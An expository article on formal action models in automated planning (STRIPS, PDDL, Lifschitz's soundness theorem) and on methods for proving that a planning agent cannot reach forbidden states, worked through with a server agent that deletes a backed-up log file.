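# Formal action models: what they prove about the states a planning agent can reach, and where closed-world assumptions fail

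## Action models and reachable states

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an action model describes each action by its preconditions (what must hold before the agent can act) and its effects (the changes the action makes). A planner is a program that searches this model for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. Robots that push boxes were an early application.

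One can also use the same model to prove that the agent cannot reach some unwanted state. Since the model specifies what each action can change, one can work out every state the agent could bring about and check that the unwanted state is not among them. Within the model, the proof is as certain as arithmetic. How much of that certainty carries over to a real robot or computer is harder to determine, and depends on assumptions that the notation mostly hides.

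### States, actions and the transition rule

A fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false, such as "the door is open" or "the robot is in room 2". Facts that no action can change, such as which rooms are adjacent, are not fluents.

A state s is a subset of a finite set F of fluents. The fluents in s are true, and all the others in F are false. Treating the absent fluents as false is the closed-world assumption. If F has n fluents, there are 2ⁿ states.

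An action a, in the form named after the planner STRIPS, consists of three sets of fluents. Pre(a) holds its preconditions. Add(a), the add list, holds the fluents that it makes true, and Del(a), the delete list, those that it makes false. The action is applicable in s when Pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, when every precondition is true in s. The next state is then

γ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

The formula removes the fluents on the delete list from the current state, then adds those on the add list. If some precondition is false in s, γ(s, a) is undefined and the agent cannot take the action there. An action with no preconditions is applicable in every state. Because deletion comes before addition, a fluent on both lists ends up true. A fluent on neither list keeps its value. This is the frame assumption, and the formula includes it without a separate line.

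Preconditions in this form can only require fluents to be true. To express the precondition "the door is not locked", a modeller adds a fluent `unlocked` and makes every action that locks or unlocks the door update both `locked` and `unlocked`.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is applicable in the initial state s₀ if its first action is applicable in s₀ and each later action is applicable in the state that the previous one produces. An applicable plan solves the problem if its final state satisfies the goal. A state is reachable if some applicable plan produces it from s₀. The empty plan counts, so s₀ is itself reachable. Equivalently, the reachable set is the smallest set that contains s₀ and, for every state s in the set and every action a applicable in s, also contains γ(s, a). Since F is finite, repeatedly applying actions to the states found so far eventually produces no new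 ones.

A forbidden condition is a formula over the fluents that describes states the agent must never enter. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state, so no forbidden state is reachable exactly when the negation of the forbidden condition is an invariant. One working plan is enough to show that a goal is reachable, but showing that a forbidden state is unreachable requires proving a claim about every plan, and there are usually infinitely many.

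In the standard textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) start from a more general object, the state-transition system Σ = (S, A, γ). The sets S and A contain the system's states and actions, both finite in number, and the partial function γ gives the next state wherever an action is applicable. Their states assign values to variables ("robot r1 is at dock d1"), whereas STRIPS states list true fluents, but either form can be translated into the other by using one fluent for each variable-value pair. They explicitly state the definition's assumptions that nothing changes unless the agent acts, that actions have no duration and never overlap, and that each action has exactly one outcome in each state.

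Not every combination of values makes sense. One of the textbook's examples has two robots, three loading docks, three containers and three piles, which gives 1,019,215,872 possible assignments of values. Fewer than 750 of them describe an arrangement that could exist. Others put two robots on a dock with room for one, or stack two containers each on top of the other. Ghallab and colleagues mostly avoid writing down constraints to rule out such states. They write the actions so that any applicable action takes a sensible state to another sensible state. If the initial state is sensible, the constraints are then invariants that hold in every reachable state.

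### From the situation calculus to PDDL

Formal action models descend from an attempt to make a program decide what to do by logical inference. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the situation calculus, in which a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the calculus uses facts about situations. A fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, often true or false. The expression result(p, σ, s) denotes the situation that follows when person p carries out action σ in situation s. Under one of their axioms, if p is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with that key. The axiom is an implication from the action's preconditions to its effect. It does not specify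 what opening the safe leaves unchanged, and the need to add those statements one by one is known as the frame problem.

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, dealt with that burden by the convention that an action changes only the facts it lists. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was finished, describes a separate mechanism, outside the logic, for moving from one state to the next. The mechanism copied the current description, removed what the delete list named and inserted what the add list named. Theorem proving was used only within a single description, to test whether a precondition or the goal followed from it. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented the system in *STRIPS* at a conference in London the next year.

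Nilsson and Fikes described a state with a set of logical formulas, not a list of true fluents, so deletion was weaker than in the rule above. Their delete list contained whatever could "no longer be guaranteed true" after the action. After deletion, a formula's truth was unknown, and the formula might well still hold. In the simplified version that later became standard, deletion makes a fluent false.

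By the late 1990s there were enough planners to hold a competition, and the committee for the 1998 event wrote a common notation for it, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), who describe it in the manual *PDDL*, meant it to express the "physics" of a domain (which predicates there are, which actions are possible, and what their effects are) and left out all advice on how to search. PDDL offers much more than STRIPS, including effects that occur only under a condition. For example, moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. But the three sets and one line of set algebra in STRIPS are still the core. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, an early tutorial from the Australian National University, notes that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it.

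### A maintenance agent on a server

An agent must delete an old log file from a server. Three fluents describe the state. `log` is true when the old log exists, `copied` when a backup of it exists, and `key` when the agent has permission to delete files. Initially, only `log` is true. The agent has three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `request_key` | none | `key` | nothing |
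| `copy` | `log` | `copied` | nothing |
| `delete` | `log`, `copied`, `key` | nothing | `log` |

The goal is for `log` to be false. The forbidden condition is that `log` and `copied` are both false, because the record is then permanently lost.

In the initial state {log}, the agent can request the key, which gives {log, key}, or copy the log, which gives {log, copied}. It cannot delete the log, since two of the three preconditions are false. From either new state, taking the other action leads to {log, copied, key}. The `delete` action first becomes applicable here, and the rule gives ({log, copied, key} \ {log}) ∪ ∅ = {copied, key}, where the goal holds. In this state, `copy` and `delete` cannot be applied because they require `log`, and requesting the key again changes nothing, so the search ends. Three fluents allow eight states, which fit in a table.

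| State | Shortest way there | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| {log} | initial state | no |
| {log, key} | `request_key` | no |
| {log, copied} | `copy` | no |
| {log, copied, key} | `request_key` and `copy`, in either order | no |
| {copied, key} | the same two, then `delete` | no |
| {copied} | unreachable | no |
| {key} | unreachable | yes |
| { } | unreachable | yes |

Five states are reachable, and neither of the two forbidden states is among them, so "`log` or `copied`" is an invariant of the model. This also follows without the table, because the only action that removes anything is `delete`, which removes only `log` and requires `copied`.

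The agent cannot reach the state {copied}, even though that state is harmless. Only `delete` removes `log`, `delete` requires `key`, and no action removes `key`. So "`log` or `key`" is also an invariant. Some invariants express a safety requirement, while others, like this one, just happen to result from how the actions interact.

Which states are reachable also depends on where the agent starts. If someone had lost both the log and the backup before the agent began, the initial state would be { }. The agent could then only request a key, which would take it to {key}, and it would stay there because no action in the model restores a lost file.

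The 1998 PDDL manual by Ghallab and colleagues contains a very similar requirement. A domain could declare safety constraints, such as that a software robot must not delete files that aren't backed up on tape. The manual's test is weaker than an invariant. It rejects a plan only if a constraint is false at the end, so a plan may violate the constraint partway through as long as the constraint holds again by the end. The agent also doesn't have to fix violations that existed when it started. On the server the difference has no effect, since no action leads out of a forbidden state. It would matter if `delete` did not require `copied` and the agent also had a `restore` action that fetches the log from a remote archive. A plan could then delete the log with no backup in place, restore it, copy it and delete it again. That plan passes through a state with neither log nor backup, but it meets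 the manual's test because the backup exists at the end. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers* page, the subset of PDDL for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints along with other unused features.

Real models are larger, and their state counts grow quickly. In PDDL a modeller would write `delete` once, as a template with a variable for the file, and the planner would create one action from it for each named file. With n old logs, each with its own backup, and a single key, there are 2n + 1 fluents and 2²ⁿ⁺¹ states. Before the agent has the key, each log is either backed up or not, which gives 2ⁿ reachable states. Once it has the key, each log is in one of three conditions (not backed up, backed up, or backed up and deleted), which adds 3ⁿ. One file therefore gives 2 + 3 = 5 reachable states, as in the table. Ten files give 60,073 out of 2,097,152, and twenty give about 3.5 billion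 out of 2.2 trillion. The short argument about `delete` stays the same length as files are added, which is why proof methods that avoid listing states are preferable.

### What follows from the model, and whether the model is true

Nilsson and Fikes distinguished operators from routines. An operator is an item in the model that a planner applies, within the model, while looking for a plan. A routine is the program that runs afterwards and moves the robot. In the server example, the `delete` operator consists of three short lists, while the `delete` routine is a command on a machine with disks, permissions and other users.

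McCarthy and Hayes had already conceded a similar limitation of their function *result*. An action that will never occur does not lead to one definite situation. For example, how someone would feel after challenging an acquaintance to a duel depends on what could have made them do it. They concluded that *result* is defined only in certain representations of the world, not in the world itself, and called this a blemish.

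The textbook by Ghallab and colleagues has a notion of interpretation that gives a usable definition of when an action model is true. An interpretation matches the model's states with situations in some environment and its actions with activities there, so that whenever an action is applicable in a state, performing the matching activity in a matching situation produces a situation that matches the next state. For `copy`, this means that running the backup command on a server that has the old log always leaves a server that has the old log and a backup. If the disk is full and the command writes an empty file, the match fails, although every row of the table above remains correct. The condition covers only the actions in the model and puts no limit on what else may happen on the machine.

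It follows from the model that the agent never destroys the only copy of the log, and anyone can confirm this by rechecking eight rows. Whether the model is true of this server is a separate question, which someone can answer only by inspecting the backup command, the permissions and the other programs running there. Ghallab and colleagues regard any planning model as an imperfect approximation, and they accept the errors of simple models when those errors are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That seems a fair standard for an agent pursuing a goal, which can often notice that a step failed and plan again. It is a poor fit for a forbidden state like the loss of the log, because a single error may cause it and no action can undo it.

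## What an action model guarantees about the world

An action model can support the conclusion that a plan works, meaning that the goal holds after the agent carries it out. It can also support the conclusion that a forbidden state is unreachable, whatever the agent does. These conclusions require different things of the model, and a model whose plans always work can still be worthless as evidence of unreachability.

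### Lifschitz's soundness theorem

In 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz proved that STRIPS plans work in the world if the model meets certain conditions. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, re-proved a version of his theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover whose small core program checks every inference. They used the proof as a sanity check on the definitions behind their validator, a program that tests whether a plan solves a problem.

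To state the theorem, let a situation w be a complete state of the world, as in McCarthy and Hayes, and let h(w) be the set of the model's fluents that are true in w. For each action a in the model, let do(a, w) be the situation that results when the agent actually performs a in w. If the agent cannot perform a in w, do(a, w) is undefined.

The model's description of a is sound if, in every situation w where the preconditions of a are true, do(a, w) exists and

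- every fluent in Add(a) is true afterwards,
- every fluent in Del(a) but not in Add(a) is false afterwards,
- every fluent that was true and is not in Del(a) is still true,
- every fluent that was false and is not in Add(a) is still false.

Between them these clauses settle the value of every fluent, and they settle it just as the transition rule does. So a is sound when, for every w,

if Pre(a) ⊆ h(w), then do(a, w) exists and h(do(a, w)) = γ(h(w), a).

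The theorem has two premises: every action in the model is sound, and the closed-world description of the initial situation is true, so that s₀ = h(w₀). If a plan a₁, …, aₙ is applicable in s₀ and takes the model to the state sₙ, then the agent can carry out the whole plan from w₀ and will end up in a situation wₙ where h(wₙ) = sₙ.

*Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, by Abdulaziz and Lammich, formally defines a situation as an assignment of true or false to every fluent, but the proof does not depend on that simplification. Abdulaziz and Lammich allow negation in preconditions, which Lifschitz did not, so they added the clause about false fluents staying false. Falsehood also matters in the server example, where the goal requires `log` to be false. If the clauses covered only true fluents, the theorem would guarantee that the backup and the key exist when the plan ends, but not that the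 old log is gone.

The proof, which *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* gives in full, is by induction on the length of the plan. An empty plan leaves the model in s₀ and the world in w₀, which match by assumption. For a longer plan, we assume that the theorem holds for all shorter plans, from any state and situation that match. The first action a₁ is applicable in s₀, so its preconditions belong to s₀ and are therefore true in w₀. By soundness, the agent can perform a₁ in w₀. Performing it takes the world to a situation w₁ and the model to a state s₁.

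We still need to check that w₁ and s₁ match. If a fluent is in s₁, then either a₁ added it, which made it true in w₁, or it was in s₀ and a₁ did not delete it, so it was true in w₀ and stayed true. If a fluent is missing from s₁, then either a₁ deleted it without adding it back, or it was missing from s₀ and a₁ did not add it. In both cases it is false in w₁. The rest of the plan is shorter and starts from a matching pair, so the induction hypothesis applies to it.

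Each action in the proof starts in exactly the situation where the previous one ended, so the theorem also assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts.

When Abdulaziz and Lammich apply the theorem to PDDL, they construct do(a, w) from the action's own preconditions and effects, so soundness holds automatically. Here they prove that two definitions of plan execution agree, which leaves open whether a real server's actions are sound.

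### When a precondition is only a rule

Soundness restricts an action's outcome only in states where its preconditions are true. The agent may also be able to perform the action in other states, where soundness allows any outcome.

Suppose the model of the server still requires `log`, `copied` and `key` for `delete`, but the real server deletes the file without checking for a backup or a key. The table gives the states the real server can then reach from {log}.

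| What the server checks | Reachable states | Forbidden states among them | Quickest way to lose the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup and key | 5 | none | none |
| backup only | 6 | none | none |
| key only | 6 | {key} | `request_key`, then `delete` |
| neither | 8 | {key} and { } | `delete` |

If the server doesn't check for the key, the agent can copy the log and delete it without permission, which leads to the state {copied}. That breaks the invariant "`log` or `key`", but no data is lost. If the server doesn't check for the backup, the agent can request a key and delete the only copy of the log. If it checks for neither, a single `delete` is enough to lose the log, and all eight states are reachable.

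The description of `delete` is sound in every row because, where all three preconditions are true, the command works and removes only the log. So Lifschitz's theorem applies to all four servers, and the plan `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` works on each. In each case, the model also yields the same proof that the agent never loses the log, but that conclusion is false on two of the servers.

A precondition can record either what is possible or what is allowed. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of an online textbook, defines a precondition as something that must be true before the robot is able to carry out the action, and then treats it as a constraint on what the robot can choose. Its robot can pick up coffee only if it is at the coffee shop and is not already carrying coffee. The first condition is physically necessary. The second may be too, if the robot has a single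 gripper, or it may just be how the designers wanted the robot to behave. A planner applies both conditions in the same way, so it never plans to pick up coffee while the robot is carrying some. But a rule that exists only in the planner can't stop a command that reaches the robot by another route.

A system can enforce a precondition by checking it when the action runs. For example, a wrapper around the delete command could look for the backup and stop if it is missing. The precondition then holds on the server, provided that the agent cannot run the command without the wrapper.

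### Under-approximation and over-approximation

The missing guarantee is about which transitions the model contains. A transition is a triple of a state, an action and the next state. Let T(M) be the set of transitions in the model M, and let T(W) be the set of transitions possible in the world W, described with the same fluents and actions. The model is an under-approximation if T(M) ⊆ T(W) and an over-approximation if T(M) ⊇ T(W).

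*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) calls a model sound if every plan that solves a problem in the model also solves it in the world, and complete if every plan that solves a problem in the world also solves it in the model. A complete model may also contain plans that fail in practice. To test whether a forbidden condition is reachable, one can treat it as the goal. If a complete model contains no plan that reaches the condition, no plan can reach it in the world.

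Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Aineto and Scala point out that a model whose preconditions contradict each other is trivially sound, because it has no transitions. Every state except the initial one is therefore unreachable in the model, but this gives no information about the world.

Their definitions compare models with the same list of actions, whereas the world has other causes of change. The more general simulation argument covers those too. Suppose that

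1. the initial state matches the initial situation, so h(w₀) = s₀;
2. whenever the world can pass from a situation w to a situation w′ in one step, from any cause, either h(w′) = h(w) or some action in the model leads from h(w) to h(w′);
3. for every situation w that is really bad, the state h(w) satisfies the forbidden condition.

If no forbidden state is reachable in the model, then no bad situation can occur. To prove this, take any sequence of situations w₀, w₁, …, wₙ that the world can pass through. The state h(w₀) is reachable, since it is s₀. If h(wᵢ) is reachable, then so is h(wᵢ₊₁), because it is either the same state or one action later. So h(wₙ) is reachable. If wₙ were bad, h(wₙ) would be a reachable forbidden state, and by assumption there are none.

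Engineers use this argument for hybrid systems, in which continuous motion alternates with sudden switches, as in a thermostat. *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation* (2014) contains a theorem of the same form: if a safe system simulates another, the other is safe too. The paper uses this to replace a system containing non-polynomial functions with one described by polynomials, which existing verification methods can handle.

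When quantities are continuous, a safety guarantee can hold even if the model is slightly wrong. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) considers two systems that track each other to within a distance ε. Every state one system can reach is within ε of a state the other can reach, so one is safe if the other always stays more than ε away from the unsafe region. Action models have no comparable margin. On the server, the safe goal state {copied, key} differs in only one fluent from {key}, which is a permanent loss.

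### How errors in the model affect each claim

Errors in preconditions affect the two claims in opposite ways. Errors in effects can undermine both.

| Error in the model | The plan works | The forbidden state is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | still holds, but the planner may miss good plans | can fail |
| Precondition too loose | can fail | still holds, but false alarms are possible |
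| Missing effect | can fail | can fail |
| Extra effect | can fail | can fail |

A precondition that is too strict removes transitions from the model, and one that is too loose adds them, so each kind of error preserves one of the two inclusions. A wrong effect adds a transition that never happens and omits the one that does.

Suppose requesting a key on the real server also empties the backup folder, but the model omits this effect. The plan `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` then fails at the last step, because the backup is gone and the server rejects the deletion. The safety claim also fails, because the agent can request a key, copy the log, delete it and request a key again, which destroys the only remaining copy.

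A model may also list an effect that the real action lacks. For example, a modeller who believes that the server archives whatever it deletes might list `copied` as an effect of `delete` and no longer require it as a precondition. The log is always safe in that model, but if the server archives nothing, requesting a key and then deleting the log loses the data.

Some errors in a model's effects are harmless. If no precondition or goal requires a fluent to be false, an unmodeled effect that makes a fluent true cannot make a plan fail.

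A modeller who is unsure about a precondition can keep two models, one with the precondition for finding plans and one without it for proving that states are unreachable. If the doubt is about an effect, the second model has to allow both outcomes, which an ordinary STRIPS action cannot do.

### Learning both kinds of model from demonstrations

Aineto and Scala show how to learn such a pair of models by watching actions succeed and fail. A demonstration consists of the state before an action, the action itself, and either the state after it or a note that the attempt failed. Their algorithm, VSLAM, keeps track of all the models consistent with every demonstration so far.

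The sound model's preconditions are all the facts that held in every successful attempt, and its effects are all the changes the learner has seen. It contains exactly the transitions that all consistent models share. The complete model contains every transition that occurs in at least one consistent model, so it needs alternative preconditions and several possible outcomes for the same action. Aineto and Scala prove that neither model can be improved without more demonstrations, and that with enough of them both match the true model.

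In the server example, suppose the learner has already learned `request_key` and `copy`, and has seen `delete` succeed once, going from {log, copied, key} to {copied, key}. In the sound model, `delete` requires all three fluents. In the complete model it requires nothing, since the learner has seen no failure. The complete model also allows four sets of effects, because `copied` and `key` were already true before the deletion, and `delete` might itself make either, both or neither of them true. In this model, a single `delete` can lose the log.

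Now the learner tries `delete` in the state {log}, and the server refuses. The reason may be the missing backup, the missing key, or both. The complete model therefore allows `delete` whenever `copied` or `key` is true, and in that model, requesting a key and deleting the log still leads to a loss. If the server also refuses `delete` in {log, key}, only the missing backup can explain it. Every consistent model then requires `copied` for `delete`, and `delete` does not remove `copied` in any of them, so the forbidden state is unreachable even in the complete model.

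Testing whether the server will refuse to delete the log means trying to delete the only copy, which would be lost if the server did not refuse. One can run the experiment on a test machine instead, but the conclusion then depends on the two machines behaving alike. Most of the safe learning algorithms that Aineto and Scala build on avoid this problem by aiming only for sound models, so they do not guarantee that any state is unreachable.

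The learner must also observe every state fully and without error, and each real action must have a single list of preconditions and a fixed set of effects. VSLAM can detect some violations, but only once no model fits all the demonstrations. If the server refused the deletion because of a network fault, the learner would still conclude that `delete` requires a backup, and nothing would contradict this until a deletion succeeded without one.

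Aineto and Scala tested the algorithm on four domains from the International Planning Competition, with 20 random problems per domain. They took successful demonstrations from an existing planner's plans and failed ones from random attempts along the way, then used half the data for learning and half for testing. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted transitions that are real) with recall (the share of real transitions that the model accepts). Complete models generally did better early on, but sound models overtook them as demonstrations accumulated. Sound models did well in the blocks domain, where the data contained 882 failures and only 66 successes, while complete models were more effective where the numbers of failures and successes were closer.

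A single real transition missing from an action model can invalidate a proof that a state is unreachable, however good the model's average F1 score. I think F1 would therefore be the wrong measure for a safety claim without the theorem that a complete model has perfect recall as long as its assumptions hold. Given that theorem, a complete model's F1 score mainly reflects how many false alarms it would cause.

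*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, an algorithm that tolerates noisy observations and learns effects that occur only under some condition or apply to many objects at once. To keep an enormous search manageable, it starts with simple models and considers more complicated ones only when the simple ones no longer fit the data. A rare conditional effect can therefore be missing from the model until the learner encounters it, and until then the model is not an over-approximation.

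### Six conditions for an unreachability claim

The simulation argument depends on the model matching the world at the start, covering every step the world can take, and being able to describe whatever is bad. For an action model, these three requirements break down into six conditions.

1. The initial state is true and complete. Every fluent listed as true is true, and every other fluent is false. If the agent had no way to request a key, even a server that ignored `copied` would be safe, but only if the agent really started without a key.
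2. The model has enough fluents and objects. It can express everything that makes a situation bad, and it names every object that matters. If there is a second log that the model does not name, the proof does not cover its loss.
3. The effects are complete. They include every change that an action can cause, including ramifications, the indirect effects that follow through some dependency in the world. Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, consider STRIPS particularly suitable for domains where people know all the ramifications.
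4. The preconditions are no stricter than the world's. Wherever the agent can really perform an action, the model allows it.
5. Action closure holds: the agent can do nothing except the listed actions. An agent that can also run arbitrary commands on the server may be able to erase the log without using `delete`.
6. There are no exogenous events, which are changes that the agent's own actions do not cause. A nightly clean-up job that empties the backup folder would turn {copied, key} into {key}. A modeller who knows about the job can include it as an extra action that may happen at any time, so the condition really concerns the events that nobody included.

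Proving that a plan works requires fewer assumptions than proving that a forbidden state is unreachable. Both proofs assume that the model has the right initial state and action effects, and that nothing else interferes. But for a plan, the model's preconditions can be stricter than the world's, and other possible actions don't matter because the plan fixes what the agent does. Carrying out the plan also tests the claim that it works. The claim that a forbidden state is unreachable is harder to test, because even a thousand safe runs don't show what an untried action would do.

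## Proving that a state cannot be reached

Trial runs cannot show that a forbidden state is unreachable, so the evidence has to come from the model. For the server with one old log, listing all eight states was enough. With 200 logs, each with its own backup, the same model has about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ reachable states, which is too many to list.

The alternative is to reason about sets of states. If a set has a short description and contains every reachable state but no forbidden one, it can be used to prove that the forbidden states are unreachable without listing its members. Most proof methods look for such a set, though some can miss one that exists.

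### How hard the problem is

A forbidden condition is unreachable exactly when the planning problem with that condition as its goal has no plan. Such a problem is called unsolvable. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) cites a 1994 paper by Tom Bylander for the result that deciding whether a planning problem is unsolvable is PSPACE-complete.

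PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Planning belongs to this class because a state with n fluents takes only n bits to store, and a program can search for a plan without keeping every state it has visited. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class translates efficiently into a planning problem. A fast algorithm for planning would therefore solve all of them quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

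Plans can also be extremely long. If the fluents represent the n digits of a binary counter, and the only actions add one to it, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. But these are worst cases, and the server model is much easier.

The count of 2ⁿ states assumes a fixed list of objects. If actions can create new objects without limit, a model can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide reachability for all such models. In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) found that the question is still decidable for a large class of situation-calculus models, those in which the number of objects, or combinations of objects, for which a fluent is true at any one time never exceeds a fixed bound. A server that writes a new log every night but keeps only the latest thirty is bounded, even though it uses infinitely many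 file names over time. Verifying such a model is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time.

Any model can be made bounded, either by blocking actions that would exceed the bound or by letting facts persist for only a limited number of steps. Blocking actions is risky for a safety proof because the model is no longer an over-approximation if the real server doesn't block the same actions.

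### Inductive invariants

A set of states is inductive if no action applicable in one of its states leads out of the set. If an inductive set contains the initial state and no forbidden state, the agent can never reach a forbidden state. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, point out that such a set exists whenever the forbidden states are unreachable, because the reachable states form one.

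On the server, the invariant "`log` or `copied`" describes such a set, because the only action that removes a fact is `delete`, which requires `copied` and leaves it true.

The five states the agent can reach satisfy this condition, and so does one it cannot reach, {copied}. Adding the invariant "`log` or `key`" would exclude {copied}, but the proof works without this invariant.

Some invariants are not inductive. Suppose that only the state {key} is forbidden. "The state is not {key}" is true in every reachable state, but it fails the inductive test because the test also covers { }, which the agent can never reach, and requesting a key there leads to {key}. Excluding { } as well gives the stronger condition "`log` or `copied`", which passes. Finding a suitable stronger condition is usually much harder than checking it.

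### Delete relaxation and pairs of fluents

Many planners use a simplified model to estimate how far away a goal is. If the goal cannot be reached even in the simplified model, the planner can conclude that the problem is unsolvable.

STRIPS goals can only require fluents to be true, so the forbidden condition needs two more fluents, `no_log` and `no_copy`. The initial state is {log, no_copy}. The `delete` action removes `log` and adds `no_log`, and the `copy` action adds `copied` and removes `no_copy`. The forbidden condition is that `no_log` and `no_copy` are both true.

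Delete relaxation ignores all delete lists, so fluents never become false. The planner can then keep applying actions until no new fluents appear, which takes at most one round per fluent. Any fluent that the agent can make true in the original model also appears in the relaxed one, because extra true fluents never make an action inapplicable. If some fluent in the forbidden condition never appears, the condition is unreachable.

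In the server example, `key` and `copied` appear in the first round. This makes `delete` applicable, so `no_log` appears in the second round. `no_copy` is true from the start and stays true because the relaxation removes the effect of `copy` that would make it false. Both parts of the forbidden condition are therefore present, so the method does not prove that the condition is unreachable. It would succeed if the agent had no way to request a key, because `key` would never appear, `delete` would never become applicable, and `no_log` would never appear.

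A more precise method, known as h², tracks which pairs of fluents can be true together. When an action adds a fluent p, p can be true together with q if the action also adds q. It can also be true together with q if the action doesn't delete q and every pair of fluents among q and the action's preconditions is possible. On the server, this gives:

| Round | New pairs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| start | `log` and `no_copy` | none |
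| 1 | `key` and `log`, `key` and `no_copy` | `request_key` |
| 1 | `copied` and `log` | `copy` |
| 2 | `copied` and `key` | `copy` or `request_key` |
| 3 | `no_log` and `copied`, `no_log` and `key` | `delete` |

After that, no new pairs appear. The pair `no_log` and `no_copy` is missing, so the forbidden condition is unreachable. Only `delete` adds `no_log`, and it requires `copied`. For `no_copy` to be true as well, `copied` and `no_copy` would have to be true together just before the deletion. They never are, because `copy` makes `copied` true and `no_copy` false, and no action restores `no_copy`.

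Tracking pairs of fluents can also fail to prove that a state is unreachable. Suppose there are two backup disks, A and B, and the agent may delete the log only if at least one of them holds a backup. The forbidden condition has three fluents: the log is deleted, A has no backup, and B has no backup. The agent can delete the log with no backup on A, or with no backup on B, and initially neither disk has a backup. Each pair of fluents is therefore possible, so the pairwise method cannot rule out the forbidden condition, even though all three fluents are never true at once. Tracking triples would rule it out, but the computation grows quickly with group size, since N fluents form about N²/2 pairs and N³/6 triples.

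### Abstraction

An abstraction groups together states that differ only in details the modeler ignores. The abstract model has a transition from one group to another whenever the full model has a transition from any state in the first group to any state in the second. Every plan in the full model therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if a group is unreachable in the abstract model, every state in it is unreachable in the full model.

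If we ignore `key`, the server has four abstract states. Starting from {log}, the agent can reach {log, copied} by copying the log, and then {copied} by deleting the original. It can never reach { }, so the log is safe. Restoring both possible values of `key` turns the three reachable abstract states into the six states of the invariant "`log` or `copied`". With 200 logs, we can use 200 such abstractions, one for each log and its backup.

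Ignoring `copied` instead is a mistake, because the abstract agent can then request a key and delete the log without making a backup. This plan fails in the full model, where `delete` is not applicable because `copied` is false. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses such failures to improve the abstraction, here by restoring `copied`.

*Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning* (Tan, Tenenbaum and Mansinghka, 2022) shows that delete relaxation and counterexample-guided refinement are related to abstract interpretation, a technique for proving that a program cannot run into certain errors. The approach extends to models with numbers, such as the amount of fuel in an aircraft's tank, which a planner can represent by a range of possible values. Calculating these ranges might never end, so the planner has to widen them in a way that makes the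 calculation stop, which may make the answer less precise.

### Symbolic and SAT-based search

Symbolic search calculates the successors of a whole set of states at once. It usually stores the set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one fluent after another and stores identical parts only once. A forward search from {log} stops when it has found the five reachable states. A backward search starts from the two forbidden states, { } and {key}, and looks for other states that lead to them. There are none, so it stops immediately. The six remaining states are again those in which "`log` or `copied`" is true. Both searches are exact, but for some sets even the smallest diagram is enormous.

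SAT-based planners write a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan of at most k steps exists, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. If the server checks only for a key, the formula is unsatisfiable for k = 1, but for k = 2 the solver finds the plan `request_key`, `delete`. If the server also checks for a backup, the formula is unsatisfiable for every k. Each unsatisfiable result rules out only plans of up to k steps. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with three fluents it has at most seven steps, and an unsatisfiable formula for k = 7 proves that no plan exists. With hundreds of fluents, the corresponding limit is far too large to check.

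Property-directed reachability removes the limit on plan length. It keeps a series of sets, where set i contains every state that the agent can reach in at most i steps, and usually many others. When it finds a forbidden state in one of the sets, it checks whether any state in the previous set leads to it. If none does, it excludes the forbidden state, along with as many similar states as it safely can. If two successive sets become equal, they are inductive and the proof is complete.

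On the server, set 0 contains only {log}, and set 1 initially contains all eight states, including {key}. No action leads from {log} to {key}, and the reason does not depend on the fluent `key`, so the method can exclude from set 1 every state where `log` and `copied` are both false. Any action from the remaining states leads to a state where `log` or `copied` is true, so set 2 equals set 1. The method has therefore found the invariant "`log` or `copied`" without being given it.

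Hardware engineers have a similar problem when they check that a circuit never enters a bad state. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) treats this check and planning as two versions of the same reachability question.

| Method | If it finds no route to the forbidden condition | If it finds a route |
|---|---|---|
| Delete relaxation | proof of unreachability | nothing proved |
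| Pairs of fluents | proof of unreachability | nothing proved |
| Abstraction | proof of unreachability | nothing proved, unless the plan also works in the full model |
| Symbolic search | proof of unreachability | a plan that reaches it |
| SAT, up to k steps | no plan of k steps or fewer | a plan that reaches it |
| Property-directed reachability | proof of unreachability | a plan that reaches it |

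### Planning around a forbidden condition

Often a forbidden condition is reachable, and the agent has to achieve its goal without causing it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) defines an avoid condition as a formula that must stay false throughout a plan. The simplest approach is to discard every state in which the avoid condition is true, but a planner that does only this may waste a lot of time on states from which it can no longer reach the goal without making the condition true.

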